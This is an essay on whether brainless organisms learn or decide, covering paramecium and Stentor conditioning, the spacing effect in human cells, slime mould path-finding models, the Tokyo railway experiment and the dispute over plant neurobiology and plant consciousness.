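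McConnell's point is the stronger of the two. In Rescorla's procedure the animal gets food without the cue throughout training, whereas these paramecia experienced a single stir after training had ended. They would have had to unlearn the association almost immediately. A simpler explanation is that either the stirring upset the cells or the bacteria were responsible all along. Moving the trained cells gently to a clean dish would help to decide, because the bacteria would stay behind. Putting untrained cells into the used dish would also help, because they should cling to the wire if leftover bacteria are the cause.

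Some of Gelber's other results are harder to explain by leftover bacteria. Her cells still responded three hours after training if she had spaced the trials out, but not if she had run them close together. The same number of dips should leave about the same amount of bacteria, so leftovers don't obviously account for this difference. But spaced training takes longer, which gives the bacteria more time to multiply. She later reported retention for up to 12 hours in cells that can divide twice in three hours.

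The cells did not approach the wire when she tested them in the dark, which Gershman and colleagues take to mean that they detected it by light. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium*, a review that gives her critics more weight, suggests that the cells may have become attracted to the wire's reflection or shadow, which would still be learning. The review mainly criticizes the wider literature on learning in such cells, where many studies lack the controls needed to interpret their results.

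One of those older lines of work shows how a missing control can mislead researchers. Paramecia in a narrow tube escaped from its lower end faster with practice, and some researchers concluded that they had learned to get away from the walls. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tried a similar task with *Stentor*, a larger trumpet-shaped cell, and in some trials put the exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, so they had not learned where the exit was.

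The best evidence for conditioning in *Paramecium* may come from a 1979 experiment by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid rather than from Gelber's work. They paired a vibration with an electric shock until the cells avoided the vibration alone. The cells did not learn under Rescorla's random control, in which vibration and shock were unrelated. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), Gershman writes that the experiment ruled out general excitability. It also used no food, so leftover bacteria cannot have attracted the cells. But the other experiments that used shock or heat had inconsistent results, and chemical changes to the water might explain some of them.

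Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning. Her experiments alone do not justify a claim that strong. Gershman and colleagues openly state that they have a theoretical interest in the answer. Most neuroscientists think that animals store associations by strengthening *synapses*, the connections between neurons. A paramecium has no synapses, so if it can be conditioned, it must store the association inside the cell, and neurons might do the same. Randy Gallistel, one of the paper's four authors, had argued for years that synapses cannot explain conditioning. Gelber had proposed in 1962 that memories are coded in large molecules, and that the code might be much the same in a protozoan and a mammal.

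### Taps on a dish of *Stentor*

Gershman and his colleagues have since looked for conditioning in *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism about a millimetre long that anchors itself at one end. When disturbed, it contracts into a ball, then takes about 45 seconds to stretch out again. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes their 2026 preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed. A device gave the dish a weak tap, which made only a modest share of the cells contract, and then a strong tap one second later. It repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten pairs or so, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, but this response faded with further repetition.

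Conditioning would produce the early rise, because the weak tap signals the strong one, but so would a general increase in excitability. A few strong taps might make a cell contract more readily at any disturbance, and habituation to both taps would then bring the response down again. The weak tap was also not a neutral cue, since it made some cells contract from the start, and it differed from the strong tap only in force.

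A random control group, given the same number of weak and strong taps but at unrelated times, would distinguish these explanations. Refractor mentions no such group. Gershman told the magazine that the results suggest individual cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms", but that claim depends almost entirely on a comparison with such a control.

Habituation in *Stentor* is much better established, and researchers have begun to work out its mechanism. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) reports that the cell learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But according to the abstract of the underlying study, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), drugs that stop a cell from making proteins sped up learning in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals. Shared molecules therefore don't guarantee that learning works in the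 same way. The study also concerned habituation, so it is not evidence that *Stentor* can form associations.

Researchers have made similar claims for amoebae. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) claimed conditioning in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* that amoebae anticipate regular events, a claim closer to the one about slime moulds that slowed down when the next cold spell was due. A rhythm inside the cell could be enough to anticipate a regular event, so anticipation does not show that the cell has learned that one event signals another.

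### Human cells and the spacing effect

People and many other animals remember more when they learn over several spaced sessions than all at once, which psychologists call the *spacing effect*. *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* describes experiments in which rodents learned to fear a place or a sound that accompanied a foot shock. Rodents whose training had been spaced froze more when they encountered the place or sound again. Spaced training also more effectively activated CREB, a protein that switches on other genes and contributes to long-term memory.

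In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues reported a similar effect in human cells other than neurons, including kidney cells, which they exposed to pulses of a chemical. According to *Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales*, pulses separated by some minutes activated genes associated with memory through a pathway that includes CREB, and pulses without gaps did not. *Engineering Basal Cognition* says more cautiously that the cells seemed to retain information better after spaced exposure. It adds that the cells were an engineered *reporter line*, altered to give off a measurable signal when the process of interest was active.

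The cells retained a trace of how the chemical had arrived. This is a memory in the broad sense that also covers the salt stored in a slime mould, but it is not conditioning, because the experiment had no cue and no reward. The cells received one kind of event in different patterns, so no event signalled another and there were no paired and unpaired groups to compare.

The spacing effect may need only a simple mechanism. Suppose that a receptor responds to a chemical for three minutes, shuts down, and needs ten minutes away from the chemical to recover. Twelve minutes of continuous exposure would then produce three minutes of activity, while four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, would produce twelve. This invented example shows how a cell could respond more to spaced pulses than to the same amount of chemical all at once. *Engineering Basal Cognition* designs small genetic circuits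 for the spacing effect and habituation.

If kidney cells show a spacing effect, then a spacing effect in an animal may depend less on connections between neurons than psychologists have assumed. By the same reasoning, Gelber's finding that spaced training worked better on paramecia is weaker evidence of associative learning than it first appears.

### How researchers received unwelcome results

Researchers who studied single cells in the 1950s did not welcome evidence that the cells could learn. Gelber told a Tucson newspaper in 1960 that her colleagues "all thought I was plain crazy when I started", according to The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*. Gershman told the magazine that the criticism of Gelber's work stuck because it fit what people already believed about single cells.

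An older case supports him. Early in the twentieth century the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that *Stentor roeseli*, when repeatedly irritated, goes through a series of responses, from bending away to letting go of its anchorage. Decades later two researchers failed to reproduce this in a different species of *Stentor*, and specialists largely dismissed Jennings's finding. In 2019 Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena tested *S. roeseli* itself and found the behaviour Jennings had described.

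Opinion now seems to be moving the other way, and not always because of new evidence. *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms*, a 2021 review, says Gelber's studies have been "rehabilitated". Yet Gershman and colleagues reinterpreted the old experiments without repeating them. They also say that both sides in the original dispute interpreted the evidence largely according to what they already thought possible.

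In the plant research, the unwelcome result was Markel's failure to find learning. *eLife* published Markel's replication, the criticism from Gagliano and colleagues, and Markel's reply within three months, a much better hearing than Gelber got. But neither the criticism nor the reply includes a new experiment. Gagliano and colleagues could have crowded some mazes together in their own dark room to see whether the controls began to grow at random, and Markel could have spaced some mazes further apart.

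Worm researchers treat failures differently again. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, exposed hungry roundworms to the smell of butanone, which should have made them like it less. In some trials the worms strongly avoided the smell afterwards, and in others they were more attracted to it than before. Tasnim and colleagues could not explain the variation and speculate that such learning might be rare in nature, but they do not doubt that the worms can learn.

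There is good reason to treat this roundworm differently from peas, even if doing so may look like favouritism towards animals with neurons. Biologists have found mutations that prevent associative learning in the worm, so it must normally be capable of it. When an experiment fails to show such learning, it is reasonable to suspect the procedure first. There is no such evidence for peas, so Gagliano and colleagues cannot expect the same benefit of the doubt.

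Conditioning can also fail in animals with neurons. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports no conditioning with the light and shock that earlier experimenters had used. The researchers then tried ultraviolet light, which these animals are known to sense through their skin, first as the cue and then as the reward. Eighteen flatworms that received weak ultraviolet light before a shock did not respond more to the light as training went on. A comparable study of peas would lengthen the exposure to light until the controls grew reliably towards it, and only then introduce the fan.

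## The slime mould in the maze

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues reported that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* could find the shortest path through a maze. They concluded, in words that Reid quotes, that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". This is the best-known experiment on the species, and it involves neither habituation nor conditioning.

The experimenters spread the mould through every corridor, so that it formed a single cell in the shape of the maze, with food at two points. It therefore didn't have to find its way from entrance to exit, as a rat would. The same team describes what happens next in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001). The parts of the mould in dead ends shrink, and eventually a single tube connects the two foods along the shortest route. The maze had four possible solutions, because the route divided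 in two at two places.

The mould therefore solved the maze by withdrawing from the wrong corridors. That is impressive for a cell with no overview of the maze, but whenever the mould had to choose a turning, it was already in both branches. Reid notes that experimenters have never set a slime mould the same maze twice, so the mould didn't have to remember anything from one attempt to the next, and these experiments don't test learning.

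### How flow selects a route

Fibres in a slime mould's body contract about every two minutes and push fluid back and forth through its network of tubes. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007) proposed in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding* that this flow determines the route. Fast flow probably stretches the fibres in a tube's wall and lines them up, which widens the tube. A wider tube resists flow less, so even more fluid goes through it.

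Their model represents the maze as a network of tubes that meet at junctions. The flow *Q* through a tube is

*Q* = *D*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/*L*

where *L* is the tube's length, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pressures at its ends, and *D* is its conductance, or how easily fluid passes through it. Conductance rises with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube that is 19% wider conducts twice as well. Fluid enters the network at one food source and leaves at the other at a fixed rate. (The real flow keeps reversing, but the model averages over the reversals.) At every other junction, as much fluid flows in as out.

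A second equation describes how the tubes adapt:

d*D*/d*t* = *f*(|*Q*|) − *D*

The first term widens a tube in response to flow, and the second shrinks it in proportion to its conductance. A dead end carries no flow because fluid entering it would have nowhere to go, so nothing offsets the shrinkage and the tube disappears.

A ring with two arms, of lengths 1 and 2, shows how the model selects between routes that both lead to food. In this example, both arms start with a conductance of 1, the total flow is 1, and reinforcement is linear, so *f*(*Q*) = *Q*. Because the arms connect the same two points, they have the same pressure difference, and the flow divides between them in proportion to *D*/*L*. This ratio is 1 for the short arm and 1/2 for the long one, so the short arm gets two-thirds of the flow and the long arm one-third.

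The short arm's conductance changes at a rate of 2/3 − 1, or −1/3, and the long arm's at 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. After half a unit of time the conductances are 0.83 and 0.67. The long arm now gets 29% of the flow, so the gap between the conductances widens further. The table continues the calculation in half-unit steps and shows some of the results.

| Time | Conductance, short arm | Conductance, long arm | Flow through short arm | Flow through long arm |
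|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 76% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 97% | 3% |

The short arm would survive even if it started out much narrower. If the pressure difference is *P*, the flow through an arm is *DP*/*L*, and the second equation becomes d*D*/d*t* = *D*(*P*/*L* − 1). The shorter arm always has the larger *P*/*L*, so its conductance grows relative to the other's until the long arm vanishes. Nothing in the model measures or compares the lengths of the arms. Tero and colleagues also tested a slime mould in a real ring, with arms of 42 mm and 13 mm, and only the short arm survived.

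However, the model guarantees the shortest path only if tubes widen in exact proportion to the flow. If they widen in proportion to the square of the flow, the long arm in the example survives when it starts with more than four times the short arm's conductance, which requires a radius only 41% greater. If they widen in proportion to the square root of the flow, both arms survive, and the short one carries 80% of the flow.

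Tero and colleagues had only qualitative evidence about how real tubes respond to flow, but they thought it more realistic that the widening would level off as flow increased. In one simulation with this levelling off, the model kept only one of two routes that differed in length by 7%, but kept both when the difference was 4.6%. The model thus shows how a slime mould could find the shortest path, but not that it always will. Real moulds often don't find it in harder mazes. When Reid and Madeleine Beekman used a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible paths, the moulds often built longer networks than they needed.

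The model may also explain a result that sounds more cognitive. Reid describes an experiment by Mori and Koaze in which slime moulds chose between a short and a long route round a circular arena. The choice seemed to depend on the ratio of the two lengths rather than the absolute difference, a pattern known as Weber's law, which also appears in the decisions of people and other animals. But doubling both lengths does not change how the flow divides, so a network of tubes would show the same pattern without comparing the routes.

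### The Tokyo railway

A slime mould that finds many foods at once has to balance conflicting demands. Extra tubes shorten some routes and help keep the network connected if a tube breaks, but they take more resources to maintain. In *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues studied this balance by placing 36 food sources on a plate in the positions of cities around Tokyo. A slime mould placed at Tokyo grew over most of the available space, then thinned into a network of tubes. Slime moulds avoid bright light, so in some trials the experimenters used light to represent mountains and water.

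They compared the results with the real railway. Their baseline was the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of direct links that joins every city. It has no spare links, so breaking any one link splits it in two.

| Measure | Railway | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length, relative to the baseline | 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Average distance between cities, relative to the baseline | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
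| Single breaks that isolate part of the network | 4% | 14% ± 4% with light, 20% ± 13% without |

The moulds' networks were similar to the railway in total length and directness, but a single break was at least three times as likely to isolate part of a mould's network as part of the railway. These figures are averages, and individual moulds varied considerably.

The experiment is famous mainly because the two maps look alike. But the experimenters put the food where the cities are, and any economical network joining the same 36 points would probably share many links with the railway. Comparing the moulds' networks with random ones of the same length would show how much of the resemblance is due to the slime mould. The railway is also not necessarily the best possible network, since Tero and colleagues point out that most transport networks developed without clear global design principles.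 The figures for total length and robustness are more informative, because networks made by adding links to the minimum spanning tree only to shorten journeys broke easily.

The team also extended the 2007 model. At each step, the model picked one food source at random to drive the flow and another to receive it. With suitable settings, it produced a network much like the railway. Some other settings gave a higher ratio of robustness to total length than either the railway or the slime moulds, 0.7 compared with about 0.5.

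### The cheapest network

Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, explain the slime mould's choice of route by energy. Pushing fluid through tubes wastes energy as friction, and the tubes themselves cost energy to maintain. In the simplest version of their account, maintenance costs rise with both length and conductance. If the other constants are all 1, the total cost of the ring is

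*F* = 1/(*D*₁/*L*₁ + *D*₂/*L*₂) + *L*₁*D*₁ + *L*₂*D*₂

where the first term is friction and the rest is maintenance. For the ring with arms of lengths 1 and 2, some possible networks cost the following.

| Network | Friction | Maintenance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, conductance 1 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Both arms, conductance 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.83 |
| Long arm only, conductance 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
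| Short arm only, conductance 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

No combination of conductances costs less than 2, so the cheapest network is the one that the flow model reaches under linear reinforcement.

The title refers to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive a system's behaviour from a single quantity that the behaviour minimises or otherwise makes stationary. Solé and Pla-Mauri acknowledge that in their account this principle covers only how fluid divides among tubes of fixed width. They treat the slower changes in width as a separate process that reduces the total cost. Under one of the growth rules they derive, tubes widen with the square of the flow. A thick long arm can then outcompete a thin short one, so the slime mould would not always end up with the network with the lowest total cost.

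Sceptics compare the slime mould to things nobody considers cognitive. Water seeping through porous ground follows the paths of least resistance, and marbles rolling on a tilted surface can settle into efficient networks. A chemical reaction can spread through a maze as a moving front. If the front travels down every corridor at the same speed, the first part to reach the exit has taken the shortest route. In *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada themselves had drawn the comparison with chemical waves before sceptics did.

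A stream running over sand is more like a slime mould than water in rigid pipes is, because the stream can deepen the channel that carries the most water until the others run dry. Rigid pipes do not adapt, so water in a ring of them would keep dividing two-thirds to one-third indefinitely.

The energy account also starts only once a network already connects the foods. Proverbio and Giordano (2026), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, make the same assumption in a different model, which represents the mould as an electrical circuit. In their ideal version, a tube carries flow only when the pressure difference across it exceeds a threshold, and they prove that this can also produce the shortest path. The final network alone is therefore not enough to tell which mechanism a slime mould uses, since both can produce it.

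Neither model explains how the slime mould finds food. An exploring branch is a dead end until it reaches something, and in the flow model dead ends only shrink, yet real branches grow. The same gap appears in an experiment that Solé and Pla-Mauri offer as direct support. A slime mould sent out two branches from one food source, the branches met and fused into a loop, and the whole network then disappeared. The equations correctly predict the collapse, since there was no second food source to drive a flow, but not the growth of the branches beforehand. The account also leaves out learning, including habituation to quinine.

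### Who sets the problem?

Solé and Pla-Mauri also object to how people interpret the maze. They write that its boundary conditions "specify the problem to be solved". The experimenters build the walls, choose where to put the food and decide that the shortest connection counts as the solution. In their view, the slime mould's apparent intelligence "does not reflect an intrinsic cognitive faculty" and appears only in an artificial setting.

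Much of this is true of any laboratory test. Experimenters also chose the task for the bees in the arithmetic experiment, and they build the mazes used to test rats. The objection is more serious when the experimenter's preparations solve part of the problem. Reid describes a maze in which Andrew Adamatzky put food at the centre. The walls cut down into the agar, so the scent of the food could spread only along the corridors, and the slime mould had only to follow it. Nakagaki's team also made their maze easier by filling every corridor with slime mould, so it didn't have to explore.

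But slime moulds have to solve a similar problem in the wild. A slime mould needs to cover food to absorb it and to stay connected as a single cell. The less of its body it uses for connections, the more it can spread over the food. Tero and colleagues report that slime moulds given less food keep more tubes, which suggests that they balance these two needs. The "shortest path" is the experimenter's description of the result, but a slime mould benefits from a short connection whether or not anyone is watching, whereas water gains nothing by reaching the bottom of a hill.

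### A trail of slime and a two-armed bandit

A better test of cognition would require the slime mould to explore for itself and make its past experience matter. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) used a test from robotics, in which they put a U-shaped barrier between a slime mould and a source of sugar. A slime mould that only follows the sugar goes into the U and gets stuck, because getting out means moving away from the sugar.

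Slime moulds leave a trail of slime as they move, and they tend to avoid places that already have it. Scientific American's *How Brainless Slime Molds Redefine Intelligence* reports that 23 of 24 moulds escaped the trap and reached the sugar. They took 57 hours on average, Reid wrote in The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where its been*. The experimenters also tested moulds in dishes already coated with slime, where a mould could not distinguish its own trail from the background. National Geographic reports that only a third of these moulds reached the sugar within the 120-hour limit, and that they spent ten times as long in places they had already visited.

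Reid says that the moulds did not need the trail in simple surroundings, which suggests that the coating mainly hindered them when they had to avoid areas they had already explored, rather than making them sluggish in general. The trail counts as memory under his broad definition. It can also mislead the mould, as in the coated dish, where slime covered places the mould had never been. Because it can mislead, the trail is a candidate for a representation, except that it is outside the cell.

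Avoiding old slime is still a simple rule, and it can backfire. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues found that the trail helped slime moulds in open mazes and simple labyrinths but not in a complex one. Moulds that entered a long dead end in the complex labyrinth could not quickly go back, because their own slime covered the way out.

The two-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a gambler with two slot machines has to decide how long to keep trying both before settling on the one that seems to pay better. In the version that Reid and other colleagues published in 2016, a slime mould lay between two strips of agar that differed in how often it would encounter food. It could extend into both, and the experimenters recorded when it stopped exploring one of them.

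The researchers compared the moulds' behaviour with ten possible rules, from "continue in the same direction as before" to the mathematically optimal strategy. The behaviour best matched a rule of intermediate complexity, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. If a mould has found six patches of food on the left and two on the right, it has a three in four chance of moving left next. This rule does almost as well as the optimal strategy with far less computation.

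A slime mould could follow this rule without keeping a count. Food makes nearby parts of the cell pulse faster, which draws fluid towards them, so a strip with more food might attract more of the mould through the flow alone. The feedback in the maze model is similar. The bandit experiment is still better evidence of decision-making than the maze, because the mould had to sample both strips and commit to one before it had full information about either.

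### Does a physical explanation compete with a cognitive one?

The trail result must have a physical explanation too, so it would be a mistake to call it cognitive and the maze result physical. Touching old slime presumably changes the cell near the point of contact, much as light and other repellents stiffen it and restrict the flow.

Brains follow physical principles too. Electric current in the brain obeys a conservation law like the one for fluid in the slime mould's tubes. Solé and Pla-Mauri themselves liken the widening of busy tubes to Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. If following physical principles ruled out cognition, no animal would be cognitive. Solé and Pla-Mauri therefore cannot show from their equations alone that the slime mould lacks a cognitive faculty. They would also have to show that the equations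 cover everything relevant that the slime mould does, and the equations leave out exploration and learning.

*On Having No Head*, a review of cognition across biological systems, draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same physics. It treats the slime mould's minimisation as a "base case" for understanding goal-directed activity in cells, bodies and behaviour. But marbles also settle into low-energy arrangements, so minimising something is not by itself a sign of having a goal.

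A physical explanation does compete with a cognitive one if it shows that a supposed mental process is unnecessary. The ring calculation competes with the claim that the slime mould compares the lengths of the routes and picks the shorter, because each tube responds only to its own flow and nothing registers length. It is compatible with the weaker claim that the slime mould's body solves a shortest-path problem, since it explains how the body does so. The four-neuron network for counting dots played a similar role in the debate about bees.

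In the maze, the cognitive description adds little to the physical one. The flow model explains why dead ends disappear and the shorter route survives. It also makes predictions that "the slime mould chose the shortest path" does not, such as when a thick long tube might outlast a thin short one. Behaviour around slime trails is harder to explain. Reid reports that slime moulds avoid areas explored by starved members of the same clone but are attracted to those explored by well-fed ones, and that a strong food signal can override their avoidance of slime. This flexibility is better evidence of cognition than the maze result, although a few receptors with opposing effects on the flow might produce it.

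## The quarrel over "plant neurobiology" and plant intelligence

Researchers agree that a slime mould often connects pieces of food by a short route, but they disagree about what to call this behaviour. Plant scientists have had a similar argument for two decades, since some of them began calling their field "plant neurobiology". Much of the argument is about words, but the words have influenced which experiments people run, and critics fear that they also influence which ones get funded.

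### The name and the protest

František Baluška of the University of Bonn co-organised the first symposium on plant neurobiology. He pointed out in The Scientist's *Plant neurobiology sprouts anew* that "neuron" comes from a Greek word for a plant fibre, and said "maybe it's time to steal it back". Supporters founded a Society for Plant Neurobiology in 2005. Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Plant neurobiology* that the field aimed to understand how plants process information from their environment in order to develop, prosper and reproduce.

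That aim doesn't require plants to have neurons, but some supporters also wrote of plant synapses and of something like a brain in the roots. Rosciglione traces the second idea back to Charles and Francis Darwin, who wrote in 1880 that the root tip acts like the brain of a lower animal.

Thirty-six plant scientists signed a protest letter, *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007), stating that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants. Their main example was auxin, a hormone that controls growth and passes from cell to cell. Supporters of plant neurobiology had likened chains of these cells to chains of neurons, arguing that a cell packs auxin into vesicles (tiny bubbles of membrane) and releases it to its neighbour much as a neuron releases a neurotransmitter.

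Alpi and colleagues replied that neurotransmitters do not travel from cell to cell over long distances. A neurotransmitter crosses the gap to the next neuron, which produces its own signal, whereas auxin itself travels the whole distance. The evidence for auxin in vesicles was weak, and known transport proteins in the cell membrane were enough to explain how fast auxin moves. Fine channels called plasmodesmata also connect many plant cells. If electrical signals pass easily through these channels, the cells do not need a neurotransmitter.

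The signatories conceded that plants have action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that neurons also use, and substances that resemble neurotransmitters. They denied that these shared features imply shared structures. This is a good argument against plant synapses, but it also suggests that the neurobiological vocabulary led to testable predictions. If auxin worked like a neurotransmitter, cells should store it in vesicles, although this prediction looked wrong in 2007.

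The letter's argument is much weaker against words such as "memory" and "decision", which describe what a system does rather than what it is made of. Alpi and colleagues proposed judging a new field by whether it leads to new experiments solidly based on earlier work. They asked supporters to find a more rigorous foundation, not to stop.

Brenner and four of his co-authors answered within months that "the gain is more than the name". Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at the University of Edinburgh, replied that "all metaphors have value". His defence concedes more than theirs, because a metaphor can prompt a useful experiment without being true. In May 2009 the society voted to change its name, and it is now the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior. The critics had largely won the argument about the word "neurobiology", but supporters went on studying behaviour, memory and learning in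 plants.

### The argument moves to consciousness

In 2019 the critics turned to the bolder claim that plants are conscious. In *Plants neither possess nor require consciousness*, Taiz, Alkon and colleagues (2019) argued that supporters had glossed over how complex the brain had to become before consciousness could emerge. Six of the paper's eight authors had signed the 2007 letter. They relied on criteria that Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt had drawn from a survey of animal brains and behaviour. Only vertebrates, arthropods (including bees) and cephalopods such as octopuses met the criteria. Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood of consciousness in plants at "effectively nil". Lincoln Taiz said in Technology Networks' *The case against plant consciousness* that if even some animals lack consciousness, plants, which have no neurons, surely lack it too.

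That inference depends on criteria taken entirely from animals. Monica Gagliano, who led the *Mimosa* and pea experiments, objected in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019) that scientists who accept without question that only brains produce consciousness may be relying on a mistaken assumption. She is right that a survey of brains cannot show what is possible without one, but this only leaves the question open. Supporters of plant consciousness would still need to say what observation would count as evidence for it, and why.

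Paco Calvo's laboratory has a project called Behavioural Evidence for Plant Consciousness. Science and Culture Today's *The Latest* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Natalie Lawrence as writing that the team is developing ways to test whether plants can perform advanced forms of learning. A positive result would matter a great deal to the study of learning, but it would be evidence of consciousness only if such learning requires consciousness, a claim that needs its own argument. The commentary complains that the meaning of "consciousness" is changing to include plants, and the complaint would be fair if a project inferred consciousness directly from learning.

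The critics also conflate cognition with consciousness. Taiz and colleagues list cognition alongside consciousness, emotion and pain as mental features that supporters have attributed to plants on highly problematic evidence. But showing that a plant feels nothing would not settle whether it has cognition.

Taiz, Mallatt and three others warned in *Debunking a myth* that claims of plant consciousness could misdirect research funding and government policy. The worry is reasonable for research on consciousness. Whether it extends to research on plant learning or decision-making depends on whether that research produces results, which is easier to check than whether plants are conscious.

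### Figure of speech or literal description?

Suppose a botanist says a root "decides" to grow into a patch of rich soil. A critic would call this a figure of speech, because deciding, in a person, involves weighing options. If the root simply grows faster where there is more nitrate, saying that it "decides" adds no prediction and wrongly suggests deliberation. The critic can add that if "cognitive" is used loosely enough to cover this root, it will cover almost anything, and calling something cognitive will then tell us little about it.

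Defenders reply that biologists often extend a word from animals to plants without confusion. Botanists and zoologists both speak of "physiology", and nobody concludes that a leaf works like a liver. On this view, people restricted psychological words to animals by habit, because they happened to notice memory and choice in animals first.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) and argues that biologists who use psychological words for unfamiliar organisms often mean them literally. Her best evidence comes from mathematical models, such as one of human decisions in which noisy evidence for each of two options builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The same model fits the choices of fruit flies. If researchers accept that it describes deciding in people, they need a reason to say it describes something else in flies. A critic might answer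 that one equation can describe very different things, such as a cooling cup of tea and a decaying isotope. A shared model is therefore better evidence for applying a word like "decision", which names a pattern of selection, than for applying a word like "pain".

In *Decision Making in Plants*, Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) defend a functional definition of a decision. An organism makes a decision if it evaluates alternative courses of action using collected information and selects between them on that basis, rather than at random. This definition does not mention neurons or awareness, and it does not require a central controller. Lee and colleagues point out that some animals make decisions without one. A medicinal leech, for example, chooses between swimming and crawling through the combined effect of 21 separate clusters of neurons along its body. People also make some decisions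 without being conscious of them.

Some plants seem to fit the definition. Dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards a tomato plant when it can reach either tomato or wheat. If there is only wheat, it grows towards the wheat, but more slowly and with fewer tendrils. The roots of *Abutilon theophrasti*, a common weed, spread broadly when the plant grows alone, whether the nutrients are even or patchy. When it has a neighbour, its roots avoid the neighbour's, but less when the nutrients are patchy than when they are even. A response to neighbours alone or to nutrients alone could not produce this pattern, so the plant must somehow combine the two.

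Lee and colleagues deny that their definition of a decision trivialises the word. They distinguish mechanisms that produce behaviour from mechanisms that control it. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a motor turns the hair-like flagella that move the cell. A separate chemical system repeatedly measures the concentrations of surrounding substances and adjusts the motor according to how they are changing. Lee and colleagues count a process as a decision only if it involves this kind of measurement and control, so a bacterium does not make a decision merely by breaking down sugar.

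This answers half of the charge. Lee and colleagues also endorse William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich's view that every organism has to make decisions to stay alive. On that view, the word "decision" distinguishes some processes from others but not one organism from another. Someone who learns that peas make decisions therefore learns nothing specific to peas until a researcher says which decisions they make and how.

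Their treatment of "behaviour" has a weakness too. They adopt Levitis and colleagues' definition, which covers the internally coordinated responses of whole organisms, and say it comfortably includes plants. But the definition excludes "responses more easily understood as developmental changes", and plants respond largely by growing. A sceptic could use that clause to exclude most of the root examples. Lee and colleagues argue separately that directional growth is a slow form of movement. That is plausible for dodder reaching for a tomato, but less so for a plant that grows more roots in one pot than another.

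### Pea plants and variable soil

The claim that psychological vocabulary adds no predictions can be tested against the experiments this vocabulary has prompted. The attempts to habituate *Mimosa* and condition peas are the obvious examples, but their results remain in dispute. Lee and colleagues describe a less famous experiment on peas that is a better test case.

It used risk sensitivity theory, which researchers had developed to explain how animals forage and in which "risk" means variability. Suppose a small bird needs ten seeds to survive the night. One bush always provides eight, and another provides either none or sixteen with equal chance. The average is the same, but the bird should choose the variable bush, because eight seeds mean certain death. If the steady bush provided twelve seeds and the other provided none or twenty-four, the bird should choose the steady one. The theory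 therefore predicts that an animal's preference will reverse as the average supply rises.

Efrat Dener and colleagues (2016) tested whether a plant would show the same reversal. They divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, but the concentration was constant in one pot and fluctuated in the other. The plants favoured the fluctuating pot when the average was low and the constant pot when it was high enough for their needs, as the theory predicts.

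The rule that roots grow towards nutrients would not have predicted this result, since the averages were equal. Treating the plant as a decision-maker led the experimenters to look for a specific pattern, which they found. So the critics are wrong if they mean that psychological or economic vocabulary can never add a prediction about plants.

The pea may not have evaluated the two pots. Each part of the root might respond only to the nutrients around it, with growth that follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. The table uses a simple invented curve of this kind, *c*²/(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the nutrient concentration, and assumes that the fluctuating pot spends half its time at each of two concentrations.

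| Average concentration | Levels in the fluctuating pot | Growth in the constant pot | Average growth in the fluctuating pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

At the low average, the plant gains more growth in the rich spells than it loses in the poor ones, so the fluctuating pot ends up with more root. At the high average, growth has nearly levelled off, so the rich spells add little and the poor spells reduce growth a lot. The preference reverses even though no part of the plant compares the pots.

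Natural selection might have shaped such a curve because it makes the plant act as though it were weighing risks. The theory would then explain why the response exists, and the curve would explain how it works, much as fluid flow explains how a slime mould settles on the shorter arm of a ring. An experimenter could test whether peas do more than this by varying one pot and keeping the other unchanged. If the roots in the unchanged pot responded, some signal must have passed between the two halves of the plant. That would rule out the purely local account, but the signal might indicate only that the plant was short of nutrients, not how the pots compared.

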